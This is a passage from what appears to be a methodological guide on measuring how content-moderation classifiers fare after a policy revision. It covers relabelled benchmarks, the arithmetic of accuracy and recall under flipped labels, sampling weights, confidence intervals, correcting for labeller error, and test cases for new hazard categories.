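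Neither kappa shows whether a model can recognise flipped items. In the first section's example, 60 of 1,000 items flipped. A labeller that kept the old label for all 60 and got everything else right would agree with the new reference labels 94% of the time. Its kappa would be 0.69, which is acceptable under the corpus guidelines.

A sensible compromise is to have a model suggest which items' labels may have flipped and let people decide. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a moderation benchmark of images and text, used model judgments only to send cases to experts, who set the final labels. Experts should also label a random sample of the items the model did not select, to estimate how many flips it missed.

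### Relabelling a public benchmark

An evaluator who has no access to a product's traffic can relabel public data. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes how Google did this to test its image classifier. Google took the test portion of UnsafeBench, which has about 2,000 images and 11 categories of unsafe content, and kept the images that fitted its own policies on sexual, dangerous and violent content. It then relabelled them under those policies, ending with 603 images.

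Relabelling changed many images from unsafe to safe. Google's violence policy, for instance, covers only "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous violence", and the paper shows several images that UnsafeBench labelled as violent but Google did not. So few unsafe images remained for violence and dangerous content that Google stopped using F1 for those two categories and instead reported the share of safe images each classifier passed.

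Recall means little when a test set has hardly any unsafe items. Google reports that ShieldGemma 2 caught all the dangerous images while two competitors caught 80%. The paper does not say how many dangerous images there were, but if there were only five, the whole difference would be one image. An evaluator who relabels a benchmark under a narrower policy should check how many unsafe items remain and search for more if there are too few.

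The relabelling had a large effect on LlavaGuard, which was built for a broader policy. Using that policy, it flagged 87% of the images that were safe under Google's violence policy, compared with about 4% for ShieldGemma 2. A company that narrows its rules and keeps its old classifier could see a similar result. But Google reports scores only against its new labels, so readers can't tell how many of LlavaGuard's false positives were correct under the original ones. Google was also testing its own classifier under its own policy, and it doesn't say who relabelled the images or how well the labellers agreed.

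### The CaseLaw study

Lu and colleagues, from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu and the University of Science and Technology of China, published a study with labels from before and after a policy change. Their dataset, MFO-RedNotes, contains 50,000 public posts and concerns hostility between men and women. It appears to be the dataset mentioned earlier with *Case as Judge*, because the size, the four risk levels and the number of changed labels match.

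Twenty expert moderators labelled the posts as safe, low-risk, medium-risk or high-risk. They worked in five rounds. In each round, a random 10% of the labels went through double-blind review, and the moderators had to redo the work unless agreement exceeded 95%. To simulate a policy change, safety experts then wrote four exemptions, each of which lowers a post's risk level:

- Emotional experiences without hostility, such as missing someone or regretting a lost relationship.
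- Constructive views, such as examples of men and women resolving a problem amicably.
- Legal or risk-prevention information, provided it does not refer to real events or public controversies.
- Factual discussion of one person that does not generalise to a whole gender.

The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The dataset also includes the moderators' notes on whether an exemption applied to each post and why. The models being tested never received these notes.

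Every exemption lowers the risk level, so the data can't show whether an outdated classifier misses newly prohibited content. Even the strict 95% rule allows disagreement on up to 5% of labels. Across the whole dataset that would be 2,500 posts, a quarter as many as the 10,000 flips.

The researchers used the dataset to test CaseLaw, their own moderation method. It compares each new post with a library of up to 40,000 labelled posts and lets the most similar ones vote on the risk level. After a policy change, moderators update the labels in the library and nobody has to retrain a model. Lu and colleagues compared it with five alternatives on 5,000 test posts:

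- The fine-tuned baseline is a general AI model that the researchers trained further for this task.
- The fixed few-shot baseline is the same general model without that training. It sees labelled examples from a library that nobody updates.
- The zero-shot baseline is again the same general model, with policy information in its prompt but no examples.
- Llama Guard keeps its original training, and the researchers mapped its categories to the four risk levels.
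- Class-RAG combines a fine-tuned classifier with examples from a library that people can edit.

The table gives precision and recall, in per cent, averaged over the four risk levels. Lu and colleagues state the averages for CaseLaw, Class-RAG and the fine-tuned model, and the others are calculated from their results for each level. The last column is a rough estimate of recall if nobody updated the method after the change.

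| Method | Precision, before → after | Recall, before → after | Recall expected without an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 77.2 → 65.1 | 76.6 → 65.6 | 61 to 66 |
| Fixed few-shot | 64.9 → 54.1 | 64.9 → 53.8 | 52 to 59 |
| Llama Guard | 58.8 → 50.3 | 58.8 → 50.1 | 47 to 55 |
| Zero-shot | 49.8 → 45.9 | 49.8 → 46.1 | 40 to 50 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 → 66.0 | 78.6 → 66.1 | 63 to 67 |
| CaseLaw | 84.6 → 82.9 | 83.9 → 82.8 | 67 to 70 |

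The paper does not say whether the researchers retrained the fine-tuned model after the change. If they did not, its drop of about 12 points in precision measures staleness, but if they did, the drop means the model had trouble learning the exemptions.

The last column offers some evidence. Suppose a classifier was right on a share *a* of the items, and its verdicts stay the same after a share *f* of the labels flip. Among the items whose labels did not flip, it is still right on (1 − *f*)*a* of the full set. It can also be right on up to *f*(1 − *a*) more, if every mistake it made on a flipped item matches the new label. With *f* at 20% and *a* at 76.6%, its new score would be between 61% and 66%. The fine-tuned model scored 65.6%, which is within that range.

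We would expect that if nobody had retrained the model. The estimate is rough, because it treats average recall as overall accuracy and assumes that the model was as good on posts whose labels later flipped as on the rest. A retrained model could also have scored 65.6% if the exemptions were hard to learn.

CaseLaw is the only method well above its range and the only one that Lu and colleagues clearly describe as receiving updated labels. They were testing their own method on their own dataset, and their comparison may mostly show the advantage of having current labels. The fine-tuned model might have done nearly as well with the same labels.

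### Using a control classifier

A classifier's score can also fall after a revision because the new labels are harder to predict. The exemption for legal information, for instance, requires a classifier to detect whether a post refers to a real event, and people find such details difficult too. *PolicyShiftGuard* observes that even a well-labelled item is easy to misjudge when a small clause changes the answer.

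A control classifier that did not learn the old policy can help to measure this effect, because a fall in its score reflects the difficulty of the new labels. In the CaseLaw study, the zero-shot model is the natural control because it had no labelled examples. Its precision fell by about 4 points, while the fixed few-shot model's fell by about 11. Taken at face value, this means harder labels account for about 4 of the 11 points and outdated examples for the other 7.

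But the zero-shot model may not be a valid control. Lu and colleagues say that its prompt contained policy information, but not whether they added the exemptions to it after the change. They say in their appendix that they used the exemption rules only to construct the evaluation, which may mean that no prompt included them. If so, the zero-shot model was also following the old policy, and subtracting its fall would remove some of the staleness the evaluator wants to measure.

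The zero-shot model also started with a low score, so its score had less room to fall (a floor effect). Random guessing among four risk levels would give an average recall of 25%. The zero-shot model lost about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the few-shot model lost about 28%. The gap between them is therefore smaller than it looks in the raw figures, but it remains. The zero-shot model's recall after the change is also within the range expected without an update, so harder labels are not needed to explain its fall.

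The exemptions also affect precision. They move posts to lower risk levels, so fewer posts are truly medium- or high-risk. A model that gives the same verdicts as before will then tend to have lower precision at those levels, however easy the new labels are. The zero-shot model's precision fell by 12.3 points for medium-risk posts and rose slightly for safe ones, which fits this explanation.

The other methods give conflicting evidence. CaseLaw lost less than 2 points of precision once its library had the new labels, which suggests the new labels were not much harder to predict. Llama Guard lost about 8 points, although it was never trained on either version of this policy. Perhaps the old policy was closer to the general idea of harmful content Llama Guard had learned.

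A better control would be a classifier that is about as accurate as the deployed one under the old policy and that its developer then retrains on the new policy. The evaluator would score each version on the same items, against the policy it was trained on. If the retrained version scored 3 points lower, the new labels would probably be harder to predict by about that much. People who took no part in the labelling could serve as a second control by judging a sample under each policy.

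The evaluator should also report results separately for flipped and unflipped items, which Lu and colleagues do not do. Unflipped items have the same reference labels under both policies, so an unchanged classifier should score the same on them before and after the revision. If the score changes, someone has probably retrained the classifier or altered its prompt or threshold. In the CaseLaw study, this check could have shown whether the fine-tuned model was retrained.

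## Calculating the gap and its uncertainty

Once every test item has a label under each policy, the evaluator can sort the items into four cells: safe under both policies, unsafe under both, newly prohibited, and newly permitted. For each cell, the evaluator needs its share of traffic and its flag rate, the share of its items that the classifier flags. From these eight numbers, the evaluator can calculate accuracy, recall and the false-positive rate under either policy.

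In the invented example below, a revision changes the labels of 4% of traffic. The counts assume 100,000 items.

| Cell | Share of traffic | Flag rate | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe under both | 90% | 2% | 1,800 | 88,200 |
| Unsafe under both | 6% | 90% | 5,400 | 600 |
| Newly prohibited | 3% | 10% | 300 | 2,700 |
| Newly permitted | 1% | 85% | 850 | 150 |

The classifier mostly still follows the old policy. It passes 90% of the newly prohibited items and flags 85% of the newly permitted ones.

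### The fall in accuracy

Accuracy is the share of items on which the classifier's verdict matches the reference label. It is the same as adherence when measured on real traffic against the current policy. Under the old policy, the classifier is right on 88,200 + 5,400 + 2,700 + 850 = 97,150 items, or 97.15%. Under the new policy, it is right on 88,200 + 5,400 + 300 + 150 = 94,050, or 94.05%.

The first two terms are identical in both sums, so items that did not flip cannot contribute to the fall.

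A flipped item has one label under each policy, and if the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", the verdict must match exactly one of them. Suppose flipped items make up a share *f* of traffic, and the classifier was right on a share *a* of them under the old policy. It is then right on 1 − *a* of them under the new one, so:

fall in accuracy = *fa* − *f*(1 − *a*) = *f*(2*a* − 1)

In the example, *a* is 3,550 ÷ 4,000, or 88.75%. The fall is 4% × 0.775, which is 3.1 points.

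The fall in accuracy is a net figure. The revision turned 3,550 correct verdicts into errors and 450 errors into correct verdicts. The 3,550 stale errors make up 3.55% of traffic, somewhat more than the net fall. The other 2,400 errors under the new policy were already errors under the old one.

The difference can be much larger. If the classifier had been right on only half of the flipped items, its accuracy would not have changed, even though 2,000 verdicts had become wrong. A classifier that was already stricter than the old policy could become more accurate after the company tightened its rules.

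The formula works only for binary labels. With four risk levels, as in the CaseLaw relabelling, a wrong verdict can stay wrong after the label changes, so accuracy can fall further than the formula predicts.

### What accuracy leaves out

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.15% | 94.05% |
| Recall | 6,250/7,000 = 89.3% | 5,700/9,000 = 63.3% |
| False-positive rate | 2,100/93,000 = 2.3% | 2,650/91,000 = 2.9% |
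| Precision | 6,250/8,350 = 74.9% | 5,700/8,350 = 68.3% |
| F1 | 81.4% | 65.7% |
| Missed unsafe items, as a share of traffic | 0.75% | 3.30% |

A classifier that passed everything would still be 91% accurate under the new policy. As in the first section's example, accuracy is high despite a large fall in recall.

On real data, too, a filter can have high accuracy and still miss most toxic comments. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) examined a European Union law that requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is but doesn't define accuracy. They built a ten-keyword filter and ran it on about 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter was almost 95% accurate, compared with about 94% for a filter that removed nothing, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

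F1 shows that something has gone wrong, but not whether the classifier now misses too much or blocks too much. The operator needs to know which, because lowering the threshold to catch newly prohibited items would also block more of the newly permitted ones. Wei and colleagues object to reporting only accuracy and F1 because these figures don't show the direction of the error.

The last row of the table is easy to confuse with the miss rate, which is 1 minus recall. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of figure for an updated toxicity classifier. On one test set, the update raised recall by 14.2 points and cut missed toxic comments by 7.8 points as a share of all comments. Dividing 7.8 by 14.2 shows that about 55% of the test set was toxic. In the example here, where 9% of traffic is unsafe, the same gain in recall would cut missed items by only 1.3% of traffic.

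### Sample sizes and reweighting

Finding flipped items by random sampling requires a lot of labeling. The evaluator would have to label about 6,700 items (200 ÷ 0.03) to collect 200 newly prohibited ones, and about 20,000 to collect 200 newly permitted ones.

Even a sample of 200 items gives only a rough estimate of the flag rate. For a measured rate of 10%, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200), or about 4 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. Sandoval and Topcu had a similar problem when they tested repairs to a classifier on blocks of 300 labels. Their recall figures had standard errors of 3 to 7 points, or 95% margins of roughly 6 to 14 points.

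The usual solution is to oversample the flipped items and then correct for this with weights. In the example test set below, each item's weight is its cell's share of traffic divided by its cell's share of the test set.

| Cell | Test items | Flagged | Share of test set | Share of traffic | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe under both | 500 | 10 | 41.7% | 90% | 2.16 |
| Unsafe under both | 300 | 270 | 25.0% | 6% | 0.24 |
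| Newly prohibited | 200 | 20 | 16.7% | 3% | 0.18 |
| Newly permitted | 200 | 170 | 16.7% | 1% | 0.06 |

Without the weights, the classifier would appear to be 67.5% accurate under the new policy, with a false-positive rate of 25.7%. The weights correct these figures to 94.05% and 2.9%.

The weights depend on each cell's share of traffic, which has its own margin of error. If the evaluator knew the shares exactly, the test set above would give recall under the new policy to within about 3 points. If the evaluator instead estimated the shares from 1,000 random items, of which about 60 were unsafe under both policies and 30 were newly prohibited, the margin would grow to about 8 points. With 10,000 random items it would shrink to less than 4 points, but those items would already include about 300 newly prohibited ones, so the evaluator would have little reason to oversample them.

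If the search finds atypical flipped items, the classifier may handle them better or worse than other flipped items, and reweighting by cell does not correct for this either.

Sampling with known probabilities helps with both problems. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate how much prohibited content its users see. Each item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from an existing model. After labelling, Pinterest weights each item by the inverse of that chance, so an item with a 1-in-10 chance counts as 10 items. The risk score affects which items are labelled but not which labels they get. In three policy areas, this sampling method raised the proportion of prohibited items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

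An evaluator studying a revision could replace the risk score with each item's similarity to examples of the revised rule. Every item needs some chance of selection, however dissimilar, because the revision may affect content nobody expected it to affect. Pinterest adds a small constant to its scores for a similar reason.

Very unequal selection chances make the estimate unstable, because a few items with large weights can dominate it. Pinterest monitors this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 100 items have a weight of 1 and one item has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that using the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. When they raised the score to the fourth power, which favours high-risk items more strongly, the interval became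 2.9 times wider than with the plain score.

Wei and colleagues suggest a simpler method. The evaluator groups items by a model's score, labels a small random sample from each group, and spends most of the remaining labeling effort on the groups whose labels vary most. In their simulation, the best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling. A poor model makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still assign the labels and each group is weighted by its share of the items.

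### Intervals for small counts

The margin of about 4 points comes from the normal approximation, which works badly for small counts. If a classifier flags 2 of 20 items, the approximation gives an interval from −3% to 23%. If the classifier flags none, the interval has zero width, even though 20 items can't prove that the classifier never catches this kind of content.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) on simulated data. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson score interval, which common statistical software provides, or a simple Bayesian interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval is also safe, but usually wider than necessary.

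The Wilson interval for 2 flagged items out of 20 runs from 2.8% to 30.1%, and for none out of 20 it runs from 0% to 16.1%. The test set above gives these Wilson intervals:

| Cell | Flag rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Safe under both | 2% | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| Unsafe under both | 90% | 86.1% to 92.9% |
| Newly prohibited | 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| Newly permitted | 85% | 79.4% to 89.3% |

The first interval applies to 90% of traffic, so although it looks narrow, it alone leaves the false-positive rate under the new policy anywhere from about 2.0% to 4.5%. That range is wider than the change the evaluator is trying to measure. Ordinary safe items therefore need a good part of the labelling budget, even though they contribute nothing to the fall in accuracy.

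Many evaluators use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test items and recalculates the score. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were also too narrow on small samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against it for fewer than 100 items.

The evaluator needs a method for paired results to calculate the uncertainty in the fall in accuracy, because both accuracies come from the same items. Pairing makes the estimate more precise. With 1,000 random items from the example, the margin of error on the 3.1-point fall is about 1.2 points. If the evaluator measured the two accuracies on separate samples of 1,000, the margin would be about 1.8 points, and reducing it to 1.2 would take more than twice as many items in each sample.

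The two papers disagree about which paired method is best. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian one, while Arawjo found that the Bonett-Price interval was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster to calculate. Both compared two models on one set of questions, but paired methods also suit one classifier under two policies, because each item again gives a pair of right-or-wrong results.

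Recall, F1 and other ratios that combine several cells need another step. For F1, Bowyer and colleagues draw thousands of plausible values for the underlying shares of correct and incorrect verdicts, recalculate F1 for each draw, and report the range of the middle 95% of results. With an oversampled test set, the evaluator can draw values for each cell's flag rate and share of traffic, and recalculate the ratio in the same way.

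### Errors in the labels

None of these intervals accounts for labeling errors, and even a small error rate can exceed a gap of three points. Even the 5% disagreement that *Case as Judge* permits is more than the 4% of labels that the revision changes in the example.

The worst mistake is to change labellers along with the policy. Suppose experts assigned the old labels perfectly, and an AI model assigns the new ones with random errors on 8% of items. Sandoval and Topcu's labelling model disagreed with people at about that rate on one dataset. The classifier's accuracy would then appear to fall by about 10 points instead of 3.1. Even if the policy had not changed, it would appear to fall by 7.5 points.

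If the same labeller assigns both sets of labels, two kinds of error mostly cancel out of the fall in accuracy. An item that the labeller misreads in the same way both times still counts as unflipped and adds nothing to the fall. Errors that occur independently in each set also largely cancel if they are equally common in both and unrelated to the classifier's verdicts. A labeller with an error rate *e* multiplies the measured fall by 1 − 2*e*, so at 8% the 3.1-point fall would appear as 2.6 points.

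The other figures are much less robust. The table below shows what the evaluator would measure in the example if each set of labels had independent errors in just 3% of its labels.

| | True value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 3.1 points | 2.9 points |
| Recall, old → new policy | 89.3% → 63.3% | 63.9% → 48.9% |
| Newly prohibited, share of traffic | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| Newly prohibited, flag rate | 10% | 9% |
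| Newly permitted, share of traffic | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Newly permitted, flag rate | 85% | 27% |

About 60% of the apparent flips in this table are labelling mistakes. Most of these mistakes come from the large cell of items that are safe under both policies, where even a low error rate produces thousands of false flips. The classifier correctly passes nearly all of those items, so the flag rate for newly permitted items appears much lower than it is. An evaluator who trusted that rate would conclude that the classifier had largely adapted to the new exemption.

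Dobi and colleagues describe the same effect in Pinterest's estimates. If 0.1% of content violates a policy and the labelling model wrongly marks 0.1% of permitted content as violating, about half of the content it marks is actually permitted. They therefore monitor the model's false-positive rate at least as closely as its recall.

Having a third person check every apparent flip removes most false flips. When there are too many to check, the evaluator can measure the labeller's error rates on a sample that experts have also labelled and then correct the totals. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

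true share = (measured share − labeller's false-positive rate) ÷ (labeller's recall − labeller's false-positive rate)

With a 3% error rate, the labeller in the example would mark 11.46% of traffic as unsafe under the new policy. The formula corrects this to (11.46 − 3) ÷ (97 − 3), or 9.0%, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to divide the expert labels between safe and unsafe items to narrow that interval.

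The evaluator should measure the labeller's error rates separately under each policy. Suppose the labeller finds the new rules harder to apply and wrongly marks 5% of safe items as unsafe, but the evaluator corrects for the old rate of 3%. The corrected share of unsafe traffic would be 10.9% instead of 9%. The revision would then seem to have added almost four percentage points of unsafe traffic, when it really added two.

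In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used an AI judge to compare two AI models' answers to biology questions. The judge graded one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. When Fiedler applied the same correction to both, one comparison pointed clearly in the wrong direction. The study compares models rather than policies, but reusing the old policy's correction for the revised policy could cause the same kind of error.

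Fiedler recommends reporting the formula's denominator for each side of the comparison, with an interval for the difference between them. A small denominator is itself a reason for caution, because dividing by it magnifies any error in the estimated rates. The effect is slight when the denominator is 0.94, but at 0.3 an error of one point becomes more than three.

Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which estimates the model's bias from a random subset of items that people have also labelled. The simplest version takes the human result on the subset and adds the difference between the model's result on all items and its result on the subset. Suppose the human labels show that 4.1% of the subset flipped, while the model's labels give 5.2% for the subset and 5.5% for all items. The corrected estimate is 4.1 + (5.5 − 5.2), or 4.4%. The subset has to be random because hand-picked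 difficult cases would give a misleading correction.

This correction is still needed when the model and people agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations with binary labels, a higher kappa reduced the number of false findings but did not eliminate them.

### Severity weights

So far every error has counted equally, although failing to flag instructions for a weapon is plainly worse than failing to flag a mild insult. A company may want to weight each kind of error by how serious it is, then add up the weighted errors. In an example from Tian and colleagues, one AI model's recall was 22.5 points higher than a single non-expert reviewer's, but its false-positive rate was also 47.7 points higher, so which is better depends on how much weight the company gives each kind of error.

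The weights given to missed unsafe items and wrongly blocked safe items can change the conclusion. In the worked example, moving from the old policy to the new one raises the number of missed unsafe items from 750 to 3,300 and the number of wrongly blocked safe items from 2,100 to 2,650. The table gives the weighted total of these errors for three sets of weights.

| Cost of a miss | Cost of a wrong block | Old policy | New policy | Increase |
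|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,850 | 5,950 | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 1 | 9,600 | 35,650 | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 10 | 21,750 | 29,800 | 1.4 times |

Reporting only the last column could make the same classifier look badly out of date or only slightly worse than before, depending on the weights. The weights therefore belong in a separate statement, beside the unweighted counts, so that readers who disagree with them can substitute their own. Wei and colleagues connect the two kinds of error with different legal rights: wrongful removal interferes with freedom of expression, while a missed item can leave people exposed to discrimination. No statistical method can determine how to weigh one against the other.

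Severity weights also differ from the sampling weights used earlier, which correct for how the evaluator chose the items and have correct values. Pinterest's estimates also weight posts by views, which measures how often people encounter prohibited content, not how harmful it is. If a company changes its severity weights at the same time as its policy, the evaluator should calculate the old and new totals with the same severity weights. Otherwise, part of the difference will come from the change in weights.

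### What to report

A reader who has the cell sizes and flag rates can calculate accuracy, recall and any weighted total, but nobody can work backwards from accuracy or F1 to the cells. A usable report therefore needs at least the following:

- The dates of the old and new policy versions.
- The exact version of the classifier, with its threshold and prompt template.
- Each cell's share of traffic, the dates of that traffic, and the number of random items behind the estimate.
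- The number of test items in each cell and how the evaluator found them.
- The flag rate in each cell, under the same classifier settings throughout.
- A 95% interval for every share and rate, and the name of the method that produced it.
- Who or what assigned the labels, and how well the labellers agreed under each policy and on flipped items alone.
- Any severity weights, next to the unweighted results.

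## Testing hazard categories the classifier was never taught

When a revision adds a category, the evaluator has few examples of violations. Nobody labelled content in that category as unsafe under the old policy, so neither the training data nor the log of blocked items contains a set of known violations. The content is also often rare. Suppose 0.2% of a product's traffic breaks a new rule against personalised financial advice. A random sample of 1,000 items would contain two violations on average, and about one sample in seven would contain none.

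When violations of the new rule are rare, overall scores barely change even if the classifier misses every one. If they make up 0.2% of traffic, accuracy would fall by 0.2 points. If another 9% of traffic is unsafe for other reasons and the classifier catches 90% of it, recall would fall from 90% to 88%, which an operator could easily mistake for noise.

But the classifier might catch much of the new category without any training on it. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small prompt classifier that its developers trained twice, once on the whole WildGuardMix training set and once without four randomly chosen topics. The table gives its F1 on each of those four topics, in per cent.

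| Topic | Trained with the topic | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The paper concludes that the classifier learned general signs of unsafe content. That explanation fits three of the four topics. But removing the disinformation topic left a near-duplicate in the training data, a topic about causing harm by spreading misinformation.

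The copyright result may also be worse than it looks. WildGuardMix assigns these topics to unsafe prompts, so the test items for a topic may all be unsafe. In that case, the classifier couldn't make a false positive, and an F1 of 62.2% would mean a recall of 45%, down from 77%.

A classifier could perform worse after a real policy revision than it did in this experiment. The developers removed the four topics from the training data, but a deployed classifier may have been trained on examples of the new category labeled "safe".

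### Writing cases from the clause

Without past violations to search for, the evaluator has to write test cases from the text of the new clause. They should be of three kinds:

- Clear violations, which anyone who reads the clause would recognise.
- Borderline violations, which the clause prohibits but a hurried reader might pass.
- Harmless near neighbours, which share the subject and vocabulary of a violation but are permitted.

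*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), which presents an NVIDIA dataset for training guard classifiers, shows a convenient way to write such a clause. For financial, legal and medical advice, it lists what an AI system should not do and what it can do. A tester can draw violations from the first list and near neighbours from the second. The cases below follow the paper's financial clause. The promise of 20% a month is adapted from one of its examples, and the rest are invented.

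| Part of the clause | Clear violation | Borderline violation | Harmless near neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised advice | Telling a 62-year-old to move her whole pension into technology shares | Telling a user who has listed his debts what "someone in your position" should pay off first | Explaining what a diversified portfolio is |
| High-risk or unregistered schemes | Promising 20% a month from an unregistered fund | Helping a user join an unregistered fund while mentioning that it is risky | Explaining why regulators warn about unregistered funds |
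| Scams to obtain financial information | Writing an email that tricks people into revealing bank passwords | Writing a fake refund message that asks only for the last four digits of a card | Explaining how to report a suspicious email |

The evaluator should score each part of the clause separately. A classifier with an old fraud category might catch the email scam but let the pension advice through, and a combined score would hide the difference. Policy staff should confirm the borderline cases first, or the evaluator may penalise the classifier for a reasonable reading of the clause.

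Near neighbours, which share the violations' subject but are allowed under the policy, show whether the classifier recognises the violation or only the subject. In a financial category, for example, a classifier that flags 55% of the violations and 50% of the near neighbours is probably reacting to talk of money.

Training data can greatly change how often a classifier flags harmless prompts. XSTest is a public test that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The small prompt classifier flagged 40% of the harmless prompts when trained on AEGIS2.0 and 5.6% when trained on WildGuardMix. An evaluator who tested only violations would not have seen these false positives.

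Language models can write many test cases quickly. Ghosh and colleagues used generated prompts to test a classifier on their three new kinds of advice, and its F1 was 0.895 for medical advice, 0.875 for legal advice and 0.722 for financial advice. A good result on one rule is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the rules are closely related. These subjects may not have been entirely new to the classifier, because the dataset's taxonomy already included "Unauthorized Advice". The classifier also received the new rules in its prompt, and many deployed classifiers cannot use rules supplied that way.

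Generated cases tend to be tidier than what people type, so the evaluator should rewrite some to include spelling mistakes, indirect requests and irrelevant detail. Each part of the clause also needs a reasonable number of cases, because a small sample leaves the flag rate uncertain. If the classifier flags 30 of 50 violations, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 46% to 72%.

Written cases can't show how common violations are in real traffic, so the evaluator should report them separately from the random sample.

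### Three outcomes for a violation

A classifier that has no code for the new category can still do one of three things with a violation:

- Flag it under a fitting category.
- Flag it under an unrelated old category.
- Pass it.

An old category fits if the operator would accept it as a description of the item and handle the item the same way. For example, "fraud" fits an email that steals bank passwords, but "violent crimes" does not. The evaluator should decide which old categories fit each part of the clause before looking at the classifier's answers, because almost any category can seem reasonable afterwards.

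Ghosh and colleagues used a mapping of this kind to compare their categories with OpenAI's. For an item that OpenAI labelled as violence, they accepted violence, criminal planning or illegal weapons as a match. For hateful content, they also accepted profanity, which may be too generous for an operator whose specialists review hate speech.

Suppose the evaluator tests the classifier on 200 violations of a new clause, and it flags 40 under a fitting category, flags 70 under an unrelated one and misses 90. It has caught 110 violations, or 55%, but put only 20% in a fitting category.

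*EMBGuard* (2026), a study of hazard detection for robots and other embodied agents, scores categorisation only on items the model correctly identified as risky. The classifier here would score 40 out of 110, or 36%, by that method. This separates poor detection from poor categorisation, but it can overrate a classifier that rarely flags anything. One that flagged only five violations and categorised them all correctly would score 100%. Reporting all three counts avoids this problem.

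Unrelated categories are to be expected because the output format requires Llama Guard to list a code after "unsafe", even if none of its codes fits.

General AI models also tend to choose an existing category even when they can reject them all. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly removed half the categories from several taxonomies and asked models whether each unsafe item fitted any that remained. On AEGIS2.0, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 32% and GPT-4o-mini 36%, and the researchers observed that both tended to force items into the remaining categories. Their own guard model, ProGuard, which they trained to recognise items outside the list, reached 64%.

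Even ProGuard's score is not very good. If half the items were outside the list, a model that always answered "outside" would have an F1 of 67%.

In a separate test on AEGIS2.0, Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 77% at detecting unsafe prompts, but it chose the right category for only 25% of unsafe items. Some of the other 75% may be items it classified as safe. Even so, the F1 alone is a poor guide to how well the model categorises content under a taxonomy that isn't its own.

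### When the wrong category matters

A flag under an unrelated category may be enough for an operator that only blocks content, but not for one that sends different hazards to different teams.

The wrong category also makes reports and explanations misleading. A monthly report would show no violations of the new rule and too many of the old one. Ghosh and colleagues point out that products usually need to tell users why they blocked a request. A user who asked about her pension would be confused if the product told her it had blocked her request for seeking help with fraud.

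Accidental catches may also disappear when the developer retrains the classifier, because they depend on where the boundary of an old category lies and no training labels mark these items as unsafe. Suppose customers complain that the fraud category blocks ordinary questions about investments, and the developer adds such questions to the training data as safe examples. The classifier might then stop flagging some of the prohibited advice as well, even though the developer's fraud test would show an improvement.

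Raising the old category's threshold, or switching the category off, can have the same effect. The evaluator can estimate this risk from the saved results by ignoring one old category at a time. If ignoring fraud cuts the number of violations caught from 110 to 50, more than half of the apparent coverage depends on that category. The developer should include the new-category cases in the test it runs after every change to the classifier, even changes that seem unrelated to the new rule.

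### The added-clause experiment

The clause against agreeing to help with a harmful request, which Sandoval and Topcu added to their policy, is an example of a rule that some classifiers never learned. Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's email account, and the system says it would be glad to help and asks which provider the neighbour uses. That reply would violate the clause even though it reveals nothing useful.

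The researchers' labelling model, GPT-5-Nano, also recorded which rule each unsafe item broke, so they could calculate recall separately for the added clause and for the rules on harmful content.

Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had recall about 12 points lower on this clause when tested on PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers placed a correction layer over both classifiers, which closed most of the gap on this dataset but left some of it on WildGuardMix.

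Despite the gap of 12 points, the two classifiers may have caught about half or more of the violations of the added clause. If half the items in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe, as the agreement figures roughly imply, we estimate from the paper's figures for adherence and false positives that overall recall was about 78% for Llama Guard 3 and 59% for Beaver. Their recall on the added clause would then be at least about 66% and 47%. The classifiers also read the harmful request, which may often have been enough to make them flag the pair.

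Labelling errors may account for part of the gap. If GPT-5-Nano labelled some harmless replies as violations of the clause, a classifier that correctly passed them would appear to miss violations. WildGuard, which had learned the clause, reached a recall of 0.91. This suggests that such errors were uncommon, unless WildGuard makes the same ones as GPT-5-Nano.

The result is hard to generalise to other new categories because it concerns one clause, and both datasets contain only single exchanges in English. In a longer conversation, an AI system might agree to help in one message and receive the harmful details several messages later. A different hazard could also produce a much larger gap. In the earlier experiment, removing copyright from the training data cut recall by more than 30 points, if all the copyright prompts were unsafe.

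### Finding hazards that neither policy names

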